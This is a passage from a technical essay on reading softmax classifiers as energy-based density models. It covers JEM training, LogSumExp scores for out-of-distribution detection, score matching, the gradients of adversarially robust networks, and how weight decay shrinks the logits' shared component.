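Grathwohl and colleagues write that they have "found a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". A generative model describes the distribution of the inputs, so one can draw new inputs from it. Their algebra holds for every softmax classifier, but it only defines a density. The cross-entropy loss contains no density term, so it has the same value for every q in the construction above. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training may still bring the implicit density closer to the data as a side effect.

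The density may not exist, because an energy E(x) defines one only if exp(−E(x)) has a finite integral. Grathwohl and colleagues' claim that any function from inputs to single numbers can serve as an energy is therefore too broad. The original three-class logits 2x₁, x₂ and 0 fail this condition. The fox's logit contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum at every point, so the integral over the whole plane is infinite and no Z can normalise it. A classifier whose logits always sum to zero has the same problem. In these cases the identity for the logit gradient still holds with LogSumExp in place of log p(x), but LogSumExp is not the logarithm of any probability density.

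Z is finite for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and continuous logits are bounded on a bounded set of inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues scale their images to the range from −1 to 1. Knopov (2026) replicates their work in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and forces every generated pixel back into this range.

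A density also depends on the input's units, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out for p(x) in general. Suppose a programmer stores each picture as the square roots of its pixel intensities and adds a first layer that squares them. The logits for each picture stay the same, but the density changes by a factor that varies between pictures, so the LogSumExp of the logits cannot be the log-density in both formats. Class probabilities do not have this problem because they are the same in either format.

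Every classifier therefore has a hidden generative model by definition. That model becomes fitted when somebody chooses the input format and trains the density on data.

### Training the density

Grathwohl and colleagues gave the name JEM, for joint energy-based model, to a classifier trained in this way. Their objective is the logarithm of the joint density, which they split into log p_i(x) and log p(x). Cross-entropy takes care of log p_i(x). The derivative of log p(x) with respect to the network's weights θ is

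$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LSE}(x)}{\partial \theta} - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LSE}(x')}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where LSE is LogSumExp and the expectation, which comes from differentiating log Z, is an average over inputs drawn from the model's own density. Each update raises LogSumExp at real images and lowers it at images that the model generates. When the two kinds of image have the same distribution, the updates balance on average. This objective depends on the shared function. Adding g changes the density and so the likelihood of the training images, unless g is a constant, which Z absorbs.

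Generating the images takes most of the computation. The method keeps a buffer of 10,000 images that it generated earlier, and it starts from one of these 95% of the time and from random noise the other 5%. It then takes 20 small steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each of which moves the pixels along the gradient of LogSumExp and adds a little noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a whole iteration of ordinary classifier training.

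On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, against 95.8% for a standard classifier of the same design, a Wide ResNet. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the other images in the batch. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that this alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. JEM's error was 7.1%, so training the density added roughly another 0.7 points.

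Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses a separately trained network to measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. JEM scored 38.4, while two dedicated image generators of the time scored 25.5 and 25.3. JEM's samples were competitive for a model that could also classify. Another energy-based model scored 37.9 but classified only 49.1% of the images correctly.

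When they trained log p(x | i) instead of the two terms above, accuracy fell to 30.1% and FID worsened to 61.8. Shift invariance helps to explain the fall in accuracy. Each class density has its own normalising constant, so adding a different constant to each logit leaves every p(x | i) unchanged but changes the softmax probabilities. Training log p(x | i) therefore doesn't determine the offsets between classes, which the predictions depend on. Cross-entropy does constrain those offsets, but it doesn't constrain a function of x added to every logit, which affects the density.

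Even a trained density can rank images oddly. Of the images JEM generated, the 100 with the highest density were all cars, and the top images within each class tended to have white backgrounds. Grathwohl and colleagues also report that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with other settings.

The instability persisted in Knopov's replication. The replication matched the original accuracy, at 92.88%, and came fairly close on FID, at 44.46. But all four training runs, two with the original sampler and two with a variant, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, after more than a day on a data-centre GPU. In the two runs with records of the collapse, LogSumExp at generated images fell from about 0.3 to about −38 while its value at real images changed by roughly one, and test accuracy dropped to between 12% and 24%.

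*Joint Flow Matching* (2026) also describes the sampling as a bottleneck and JEM's images as worse than those of dedicated generators. Methods have improved since 2019. Knopov cites one by Yin and colleagues that uses a different sampler and two training stages and reaches an FID of about 9. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines joint training with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it. The aim is a single network that classifies accurately, resists attacks and generates images.

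*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost only on images. Cheng and Courville are an exception. They applied the same two-part objective to jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses JEMs as an experimental tool because researchers can train a single network on both parts of the objective instead of comparing two separately built models.

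*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) takes a more cautious approach with a speech classifier that was not trained as a density model. It freezes the classifier and computes JEM-style gradients from it, but uses them only as input to a second network, which learns the density gradient from data. This makes sense if the classifier's own density gradient is arbitrary.

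### Detecting unusual inputs

The density reading has had its widest practical use in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag inputs unlike those a network was trained on. For example, a classifier for ten kinds of object has to assign one of its ten labels even to a photograph of a house number. A common baseline flags an input when its highest class probability is low, but networks are often confident about out-of-distribution inputs too.

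*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) flags an input as out-of-distribution when the LogSumExp of its logits is low, meaning its energy is high. This requires no retraining. In one of the paper's examples, a network gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, but LogSumExp was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. When the top probability is nearly one, LogSumExp is nearly equal to the largest logit, so the score separated these two images by the size of that logit.

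They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images passed, then counted how many unusual images also passed. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, an average of 51.0% of unusual images passed across six collections when scored by the highest probability, and 33.0% when scored by LogSumExp. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. The benefit was smaller when measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unusual image as more unusual than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, and the highest probability did better on two of the six collections.

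These gains come from the part of the logits that the predictions do not determine. If a developer subtracts LogSumExp from every logit, which turns the logits into log-probabilities, every prediction stays the same, but LogSumExp becomes zero for every input and the detector cannot tell inputs apart. Another choice of g could make the detector flag only the ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs", but their proof concerns the implicit density, with which the score agrees by definition. To connect the score to the data, they argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of training examples, which is true for some examples but not others. For a cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the loss pushes the cat's logit up with strength 0.335 and the other two down with strengths 0.245 and 0.090. The pushes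 add up to zero, so they spread the logits apart without raising their average. If each logit moved in proportion to its push, LogSumExp would rise by 0.155 per unit of step size, for a small step, and the energy would fall. If the photograph showed a fox and the logits were the same, LogSumExp would fall by 0.42 per unit and the energy would rise.

So an ordinary network can have a high LogSumExp on familiar images because it has learned to separate their logits widely, and LogSumExp may be a useful sign of familiarity without estimating density. A comparison with JEM, which is trained to model density using LogSumExp, also suggests this. With house numbers as the unusual images, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for LogSumExp from an ordinary network and 0.67 for JEM's density. With CIFAR-100 images, the figures are 0.87 and 0.67. The networks differ in other respects, and JEM's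 training is only approximate, but if the score worked by estimating density, one would expect training the density to help.

Knopov found an even less reliable signal in JEM. At 8 of 14 checkpoints from two training runs that differed only in random seed, house-number images had a higher implicit density on average than CIFAR-10 images. Near the end of training, one run reached an AUROC of 0.608, and the other fell to 0.497 after peaking at 0.568.

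The score can also be trained directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a penalty for high energy on ordinary images and low energy on images from a large outside collection. On CIFAR-10, the share of unusual images that passed as ordinary dropped to 3.3%. The penalty constrains the shared function, at least near the images it covers, without estimating a density.

Scores from logits look weaker on larger tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that, on average, more than 60% of unusual images passed at the 95% threshold for four such scores, including LogSumExp. They argue that these scores measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether the input is unusual. A photograph with several objects in it is ordinary but hard to label, and a classifier may confidently label an airplane as a dog. This argument fits the highest probability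 exactly but fits LogSumExp less well, because LogSumExp also depends on the shared part of the logits. Both scores still did poorly in the tests.

Even the exact density p(x) of ordinary inputs is not enough to decide whether x is unusual, because that depends on the ratio of x's density among unusual inputs to p(x). Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones a bell curve centred on 2. The density of ordinary inputs is the same at −2 and 2, although an input of 2 is far more likely to be unusual. A detector that uses this density has an AUROC of about 0.86. A density model with its centre wrongly placed far to the left treats larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92.

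Work from 2026 still uses LogSumExp but tries to correct its flaws. *CORE* (2026) finds that scores from logits are the most consistent across network architectures, but that they all miss unusual images that produce confident logits, because the last layer computes the logits from only part of the information in its input features. CORE therefore also uses the part of the features that the logits discard. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for some classes having larger logits than others on all inputs. It subtracts each class's average logit over ordinary images before taking LogSumExp. If someone adds g to every logit, this subtraction removes the average of g over those images, but the variation of g from one input to the next stays in the score.

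## Why do the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful?

Cross-entropy does not favour any shared function g, so the logit maps of an ordinary network could be noise. In practice they are often good enough to locate an object in a photograph, as Simonyan and colleagues showed on ImageNet. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps look structured to the extent that the network's implicit density matches the density of real images. The maps improved when they trained networks to match the real density better, and deteriorated when they trained them to match it worse. However, a simple penalty on the size of the gradient, which does not fit any density, improved the maps about as much. Networks trained to withstand small changes to their inputs also have clearer gradients.

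Researchers disagree about how structured the gradient maps of ordinary networks are. Srinivas and Fleuret call them "highly structured", but *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the input gradients of deep networks as scattered and noisy. Both descriptions can fit the same map, because the largest values may cluster on the object while neighbouring pixels inside the cluster vary without visible pattern.

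### The density-alignment hypothesis

In the energy-based reading, the logit gradient for class i is ∇log p(x | i). Let $p_{\text{data}}(x \mid i)$ be the density of real inputs in the class. According to the hypothesis, the map for class i looks meaningful when

$$\nabla f_i(x) \approx \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid i)$$

The gradient of the log-density of noisy images is a rescaled denoising correction. If D(x, σ) is an ideal denoiser's best estimate of the clean image, given an image x with noise of strength σ, then the gradient is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². The correction follows the outlines and textures in the photograph, so a logit gradient that matched this gradient would too.

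Srinivas and Fleuret tested by experiment whether a better match between the densities produces clearer maps. The claim that ordinary training happens to produce a reasonable match needs separate evidence. They offer it as a conjecture and acknowledge that they cannot say why it should be true.

### Score matching

To test the claim about clearer maps, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to train the implicit density. The energy-based models of Grathwohl and colleagues generate images during training because their objective includes the normalising constant Z. Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids Z because it compares the gradients of log-densities with respect to x, called scores, and Z does not vary with x.

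The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the two gradients over real images of class i:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left\| \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid i) \right\|^2$$

Nobody knows the gradient of the real log-density, but it can be eliminated. Expanding the square gives a term with only the logit gradient, a term with only the data gradient, which training cannot change, and a product of the two. Integration by parts turns the product into second derivatives of the logit, provided that the real density fades to zero at the edge of the input space. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

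$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[ \operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 f_i(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \nabla f_i(x) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The Hessian ∇²f_i(x) contains the second derivatives of the logit with respect to each pair of input coordinates. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures how the logit curves around the image. A negative trace means that the logit mostly falls as one moves away. The objective therefore rewards a logit that is nearly flat at real images and falls off around them, so that each real image lies near a peak of the implicit density.

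This recovers the right density in a simple one-dimensional case. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's logit is f(x) = −ax²/2, with a learned in training. The gradient is −ax and the second derivative is −a, so the objective equals a²/2 − a. It is smallest at a = 1, which gives the logit of the correct bell curve.

#### Estimating the trace

The trace is expensive to compute. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input coordinates, and an exact calculation takes about one extra backward pass for each of them. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the sum with an average over random vectors v, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

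$$\operatorname{tr} H = \mathbb{E}_v\left[ v^{\top} H v \right]$$

The product on the right sums every entry of H multiplied by two entries of v. For an entry off the diagonal, the two entries of v are independent and their product averages to zero. For a diagonal entry, the product is a square and averages to one, so only the trace remains. A single random vector gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the trace. Computing it still requires second derivatives, and training must differentiate the result again with respect to the weights.

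Srinivas and Fleuret remove the second derivatives with a Taylor expansion. If v is random noise with a small standard deviation σ, then

$$f_i(x + v) \approx f_i(x) + \nabla f_i(x)^{\top} v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} \nabla^2 f_i(x)\, v$$

Averaging over the noise eliminates the middle term, because v is as likely to point one way as the other. The last term averages to σ²/2 times the trace. Rearranging gives the estimate

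$$h(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\left[ f_i(x + v) - f_i(x) \right]$$

This requires only forward passes through the network, to compute the logits of the image and some noisy copies. In effect, h(x) measures how much noise raises or lowers the logit on average.

A large σ makes the Taylor expansion inaccurate, while a small σ makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. For quadratic functions, Srinivas and Fleuret show that the variance exceeds that of Hutchinson's estimator by at most 4‖∇f_i(x)‖²/σ², so halving σ quadruples this bound. They point out that score matching limits the extra variance because its objective penalises large gradients.

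A trained rectifier network is piecewise linear in its input, so its exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and carry no information about the density. The estimate h(x) is faster to compute and is still affected by bends in the function within roughly σ of x.

#### Keeping the training stable

Score matching can fail when the training set is finite. If a one-dimensional data set consists of a single example at x = 0, the objective for the logit −ax²/2 is −a, which has no minimum. Training would increase a without limit and turn the density into a spike on that example. A flexible network can do the same at every training image.

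Srinivas and Fleuret therefore add a penalty on the square of the estimated trace. Their full loss for an image of class i is

$$\ell_i(x) + \lambda \left( h(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \nabla f_i(x) \right\|^2 + \mu\, h(x)^2 \right)$$

In the main experiment, λ is 10⁻³ and μ is 10⁻⁴. With this μ, h + μh² has its minimum at a trace of −5,000, so lowering the trace further increases this sum. The penalty strongly affects accuracy, which was only 34.46% with μ ten times smaller and the same λ, and 9.08% when λ was also ten times larger.

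Adding the same function g to every logit leaves ℓ_i unchanged but changes everything in the bracket, so this loss, unlike cross-entropy alone, is lower for some choices of g than for others.

### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The first was an ordinary baseline, and the second used the score-matching loss. The third used what they call anti-score-matching, which rewarded a large positive trace, up to a limit of 1,000, so that real images would lie in dips of the density. The fourth added only a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

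| Network | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matched | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matched | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm regularised | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The GAN-test, named after a family of image generators called generative adversarial networks, measures whether one network can recognise images generated from another. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and repeatedly moved the pixels along the gradient of one class's logit. They then counted how often a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting images to the intended class. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks were smoother and less noisy.

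They also examined the density around test images directly, using the ratio p(x + η | i)/p(x | i) = exp(f_i(x + η) − f_i(x)), where η is random noise. In the baseline, noisy images had a higher density than real ones. Anti-score-matching made the density rise more steeply with noise, while score matching and the gradient penalty made it less sensitive to noise. This check is very close to the training objective, since h(x) is an average of the same logit differences. It confirms that the training worked as intended near real images, but it gives little evidence about the density elsewhere.

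#### Deleting pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret used the pixel-perturbation test to assess the maps as explanations. They ranked pixels by the size of the logit gradient, replaced the least important ones with the image's mean pixel value, and measured accuracy.

One comparison used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove, then tested the same network on the resulting images. The score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks kept their accuracy best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But a network that tolerates missing pixels will keep its accuracy under almost any ranking of the pixels, and the penalties may well have made the networks more tolerant.

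The other comparison removes this problem by using the ordinary baseline to classify every damaged image, whichever of the four networks' gradients ranked the pixels. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks again performed best, identifying dispensable pixels for the baseline more accurately than the baseline's own gradients did. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

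A different network's gradients depend on that network's weights, so they can describe the baseline only where the two networks have learned something in common. What they share is probably the position of the object, since a map that separates object from background would score well for any reasonable classifier. The texture of the map may also matter. Deleting scattered pixels leaves small spots across the image, which could disrupt an ordinary network's predictions more than deleting a solid patch of background. A smoother map would then score better even if it was no more accurate about which pixels matter.

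### Does the density cause the structure?

The experiment shows that a training penalty on the logits can make their gradients clearer or noisier. Accuracy fell in every modified network, by 5.8 percentage points with score matching, so the penalties must have changed the differences between logits as well as their shared part, and with them the log-probability gradients. The experiment therefore does not show that the shared part is responsible for the change in clarity.

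A cleaner test would be to freeze a trained classifier, attach a branch that adds the same g to every logit, and train only that branch by score matching. The predictions would not change, so any improvement in the maps would have to come from the density. None of the four networks meets this condition. The VGG19 demonstration by Lerma and Lucas does, but they built g to highlight a corner of the image, and it was unrelated to the density of photographs.

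The GAN-test also mixes the two parts, because following the gradient of a logit makes the image both more typical in general and more characteristic of class i. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may respond to similar patterns, including ones people would not recognise. Part of the baseline's 59.47% could come from these shared patterns, and that part would not be evidence about density. Comparing the log-probability gradients of the four networks would have helped, since they do not contain g.

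#### The gradient penalty

The results for the gradient-norm regularised network are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its penalty corresponds to the term ½‖∇f_i(x)‖² in score matching, without the trace. This term does not refer to the real density, and on its own it is smallest for a completely flat logit. Yet this network had a higher GAN-test score than the score-matched one, lost less accuracy and produced equally clear maps. The result surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, who infer that the penalty leads to density modelling without being designed to, but leave the reason open. One could equally conclude that small gradients make maps clearer, and that score matching helps mainly because it also penalises large gradients.

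Shift invariance makes the result harder to explain. Some function has a gradient that cancels ∇f_i at every training image. If the penalty applies to the logit of the correct class, as it does in the score-matching loss, adding that function to every logit would bring the penalty to zero and leave blank maps without changing any prediction. Training did not produce this solution, since the network's maps were not blank and its accuracy had dropped by 1.4 points. So the penalty alone does not predict the outcome, and how training reaches a solution seems to matter.

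The score-matching results also depend heavily on the settings. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of λ and μ. With λ at 10⁻³, raising μ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ lowered the GAN-test score from 73.39% to 40.72%, although accuracy only fell from 72.34% to 71.37%. Seven of the 20 networks had an accuracy above 75%, and their GAN-test scores ranged from 63.96% to 85.64%. The best one, with λ at 10⁻⁵ and μ at 10⁻³, had an accuracy of 75.37% and beat the gradient-norm regularised network on the GAN-test. This compares the best of 20 settings with a single reported setting, so it doesn't settle which method is better. If the match with the real density produces the structure in the gradients, the match must vary erratically with the settings, but the sweep did not measure the match separately.

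The difference between the score-matched and anti-score-matched networks, 72.75% against 16.40%, is too large for the sweep to cast doubt on. Making real images into dips in the density clearly ruins the gradients. But anti-score-matching also makes the logits bend sharply near real images, so either density or smoothness could explain the difference.

### Gradients of robust networks

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool it. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) describes the input gradients of networks trained this way as loosely resembling the input image, while those of standard networks are noisier.

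That comparison uses gradients of the loss, which do not change when the same function is added to every logit. The improvement under adversarial training must therefore involve the differences between logits, and a better implicit density cannot be the whole reason robust networks have clearer gradients.

#### Changes that no real image would contain

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, propose an explanation that starts from the assumption that real images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values, rather than from density. Small changes along the surface produce other plausible images, such as the same cat in slightly different light. Changes off the surface, such as adding static, produce images that do not occur in the data.

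Any input gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part that points away from it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface equals the average squared output change caused by the off-surface part of the noise, divided by the average squared output change caused by all of the noise. So if off-surface changes to the input don't affect a network's output, its gradients lie along the surface and look like plausible changes to an image.

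Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation for why robust training, which penalises sensitivity in all directions, would remove the off-surface part first. They argue that the network must react to differences between real cats and real dogs to keep the cross-entropy low, but doesn't need to react to static. They present this argument as informal and rely on experiments to support it.

They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, at many strengths and with ten random seeds. To find the surface, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and took 128 directions along the surface at each image. They used the gradient of the log-density from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as a stand-in for the ideal gradient. They then used a separate network to measure how visually similar the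 classifier's gradients were to this stand-in.

With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. Stronger training first reduced only the off-surface sensitivity, and the gradients looked increasingly like those of the diffusion model. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients looked less like the diffusion model's. Networks of intermediate robustness that were still accurate had the clearest gradients.

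This is a natural explanation for why the gradient penalty worked on CIFAR-100. The penalty removes sensitivity that classification does not need, and the remaining gradient follows the image. This may also explain why score matching helped, since it contains the same penalty and favors logits that fall when noise is added.

#### Logit gradients or log-probability gradients

The theory and the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues concern different gradients. Their theory describes an ideal classifier, which knows the true density of every class. They divide an image into a signal, the part that depends on the class, and a distractor, such as a background that is equally common with every class. The log-probability gradient of the ideal classifier is

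$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

The distractor contributes the same vector to every class's density gradient, so it cancels, just as ∇g does, and the ideal log-probability gradient does not include the background. If the logits were exact log-densities, the logit gradient would be only the first term, ∇log p(x | i), and would include the background.

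The experiments, however, used gradients computed before the softmax. The diffusion model's gradient also contains the background, because it describes the whole image. The measured resemblance therefore supports the density-alignment hypothesis for robust networks at least as much as the theory about the signal. The two accounts are compatible if robust training is one way of aligning the implicit density with the data.

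The main CIFAR-10 comparison bears most directly on the shared function. Srinivas and colleagues compared the sum of the logit gradients of all ten classes with a diffusion model that ignores class labels. This sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit. Centring the logits would make it zero at every image without changing the predictions. In the three-class example, adding g changes the sum from (2, 1) to (−4, 16). The predictions therefore don't constrain the sum at all, yet in moderately robust networks it resembles the gradient of a real image density.

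In the energy-based reading, the density gradient weights each class's logit gradient by its probability, so the plain sum is not quite equal to it. But comparing the predicted class's logit gradient with a diffusion model that takes labels into account gave qualitatively the same result.

#### The energy of robust classifiers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, plotted the energy of the correct class, which is minus its logit, around a CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary classifier, the photograph had a high energy, the surface around it was steep, and the lowest energies lay some distance away. In an adversarially trained classifier, the surface was flatter and the photograph's energy was lower. Following the ordinary classifier's logit gradient therefore tends to lead away from real images.

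They attribute the difference to the training procedure. An attack on a photograph finds a nearby image with higher energy for the correct class, and the next weight update lowers the energy there. Repeating this flattens the energy around each training image. Their measurements of the correct-class energy over 50 epochs of training fit this account. The energy of the input alone, which is the negative LogSumExp of the logits, rose in some updates and fell in others, with changes around zero. Even adversarial training therefore did not push the implicit density of the inputs in a consistent direction.

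Zhu and colleagues then generated images of ships with a robust classifier by following either the loss gradient or the logit gradient. In a visual comparison of ten images per method, the logit gradient gave better pictures. The researchers suggest that the loss gradient includes label-independent noise from the poorly trained energy of the input. This conflicts with the algebra, because a function shared by all the logits cancels in the loss gradient but remains in the logit gradient. If the logit gradient really produces better ships, the shared part of this robust network contributes something useful.

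Random noise can replace adversarial attacks in training. Ordinary classifiers trained on noisy images had nearly the same accuracy at three noise levels. The networks trained with the strongest noise could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, while the shapes from those trained with the weakest noise were hard to make out. Training the joint density explicitly together with adversarial examples gave an Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied generated images, of 8.80 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.50 for an ordinary robust classifier. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* also uses adversarial training to fit a classifier's density, because the usual sampling is unstable. Robust training and density modelling thus work well together, though this does not make every robust classifier a faithful density model.

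Later energy-based studies found limits. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers Under the Lens of Energy-Based Models* (2024) examined the attacks used in adversarial training. When an attack aimed for any wrong answer, the altered images had much lower energy than the original photographs. The implicit density therefore rated them as more typical than real data, which a density that matched real photographs should not do. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong class, the altered images had higher energy than the originals. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* that robust classifiers have trouble generating images that are both good and varied.

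### Does ordinary training align the density?

Most of this evidence counts against the conjecture that ordinary training aligns the implicit density by accident. The CIFAR-100 baseline had a higher density on noisy images than on real ones. Part of that result could come from averaging ratios. If noise doubled the density half the time and halved it the other half, the average ratio would be 1.25, even though noise raised and lowered the density equally often. But real photographs almost never contain random noise, so under the real density the ratio should be well below one. The steep energy surface that Zhu and colleagues plotted and the weak resemblance between ordinary gradients and the diffusion model's also count against the conjecture.

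In classifier guidance, a diffusion model adds the input gradient of a classifier at each denoising step to steer the image towards a chosen class. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) measures how much this gradient changes between neighbouring steps, relative to the change in the image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the gradients of a non-robust classifier were unstable, and the paper concludes that they are unsuitable for guidance. The test measures how stable the gradients are, not how well they agree with a density. It is also a hard test for a network trained only on clean images, because the intermediate images are noisy.

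Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, may align the density unintentionally by acting like a hidden penalty on gradient size. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue for a related effect, in which a larger learning rate leads to solutions whose output curves less sharply as the input changes, so small perturbations change the attribution maps less. Their proof assumes a smooth loss and a network close to convergence, and they tested the effect on several architectures.

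But Mehrpanah and colleagues compute attributions from log-probabilities, and they note that logit gradients are more common. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the log-probabilities, so it does not change the curvature in their proof either. Their result could explain why the part of an ordinary gradient that affects predictions is fairly smooth, but it does not explain the shared part.

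The network's architecture is another explanation, and it does not depend on a density. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* attributes the fine-grained variation in input gradients to the architecture, through its effect on the sharpness of the network's function. If the architecture causes much of this noise, it may also cause some of the structure that makes gradients look meaningful.

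A simpler possibility is that the shared part of an ordinary network's logits is too small to hide the class-specific part. An attack by Zhu and colleagues gives some support for this. They changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 of its range. Following the loss gradient reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.39% to 0.12%, and following only the gradient of the correct class's logit reduced it to 0.11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78.54% to 0.08% with the loss gradient and to 0.10% with the logit gradient. If the logit gradient consisted almost entirely of a shared part, following it would have lowered all the logits together and changed few predictions. The test is coarse, because ordinary classifiers are so fragile that even a modest class-specific part might defeat them.

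## Does ordinary training fix the shared part of the logits?

Cross-entropy has the same value for every shared function g, so the loss alone does not determine g. But g in a trained network also depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and usually weight decay. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, and gradient descent on the loss cannot change the part of that layer that produces the mean logit. Weight decay then shrinks this part towards zero. A network trained in this way has logits that add up to nearly the same number at every input, and its logit gradients are nearly determined by its predictions. This does not hold for networks trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

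### The loss gradient sums to zero

The loss for an example of class i is the LogSumExp of the logits minus $f_i$. The derivative of LogSumExp with respect to $f_j$ is $p_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = i \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probabilities add up to one, so these derivatives add up to zero. The same holds when the target is a smoothed label or another model's output, as *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) points out, because those also add up to one.

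The last layer usually computes $f(x) = W h(x) + b$. Here h(x) is a list of m features from the layers below, W has one row of m weights for each class, and b is a list of constants. The loss gradient for the weight between feature k and class j is the derivative above multiplied by $h_k(x)$, so adding these gradients over all the classes gives zero. Let s be the sum of the rows of W, a vector with one entry per feature. No training example ever produces a loss gradient for s, and s determines how the mean logit varies with the input:

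$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{C}\, s \cdot h(x) + \bar b$$

Adding the same vector to every row of W also leaves the loss gradient at the features unchanged, so under plain gradient descent the layers below learn the same features whatever s is. The mean logit is therefore a weighted sum of learned features, with weights that the loss never influences. An ordinary last layer cannot add an arbitrary g to the logits, which may help explain why the gradient penalty in the CIFAR-100 experiment did not blank out the maps.

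### Gradient descent and weight decay

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the same constraint from a symmetry. Adding the same constant to every entry in a column of W leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the loss gradient has no component in that direction and the column's total stays constant. They compare this to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. Their proof concerns gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. The column totals, which are the entries of s, also stay constant with steps of any size and with random batches, because the entries of each column's update sum to zero.

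Without weight decay, s keeps its initial value. If the initial weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the average row is smaller than a typical row by a factor of √C. The average row is about a third the size of a typical row with 10 classes and about 3% with 1,000, so the shared part starts out small in networks with many classes.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay constant. The loss gradient keeps rebuilding the differences between rows, but nothing rebuilds s. After n steps

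$$s_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\, s_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay constant of 0.0005 and 78,200 steps (200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128), the factor is $0.99995^{78200}$, so about 2% of the initial sum is left. If the learning rate fell to 0.01 halfway through instead of staying constant, about 12% would be left. With momentum in its common form and a coefficient of 0.9, s shrinks about ten times as fast.

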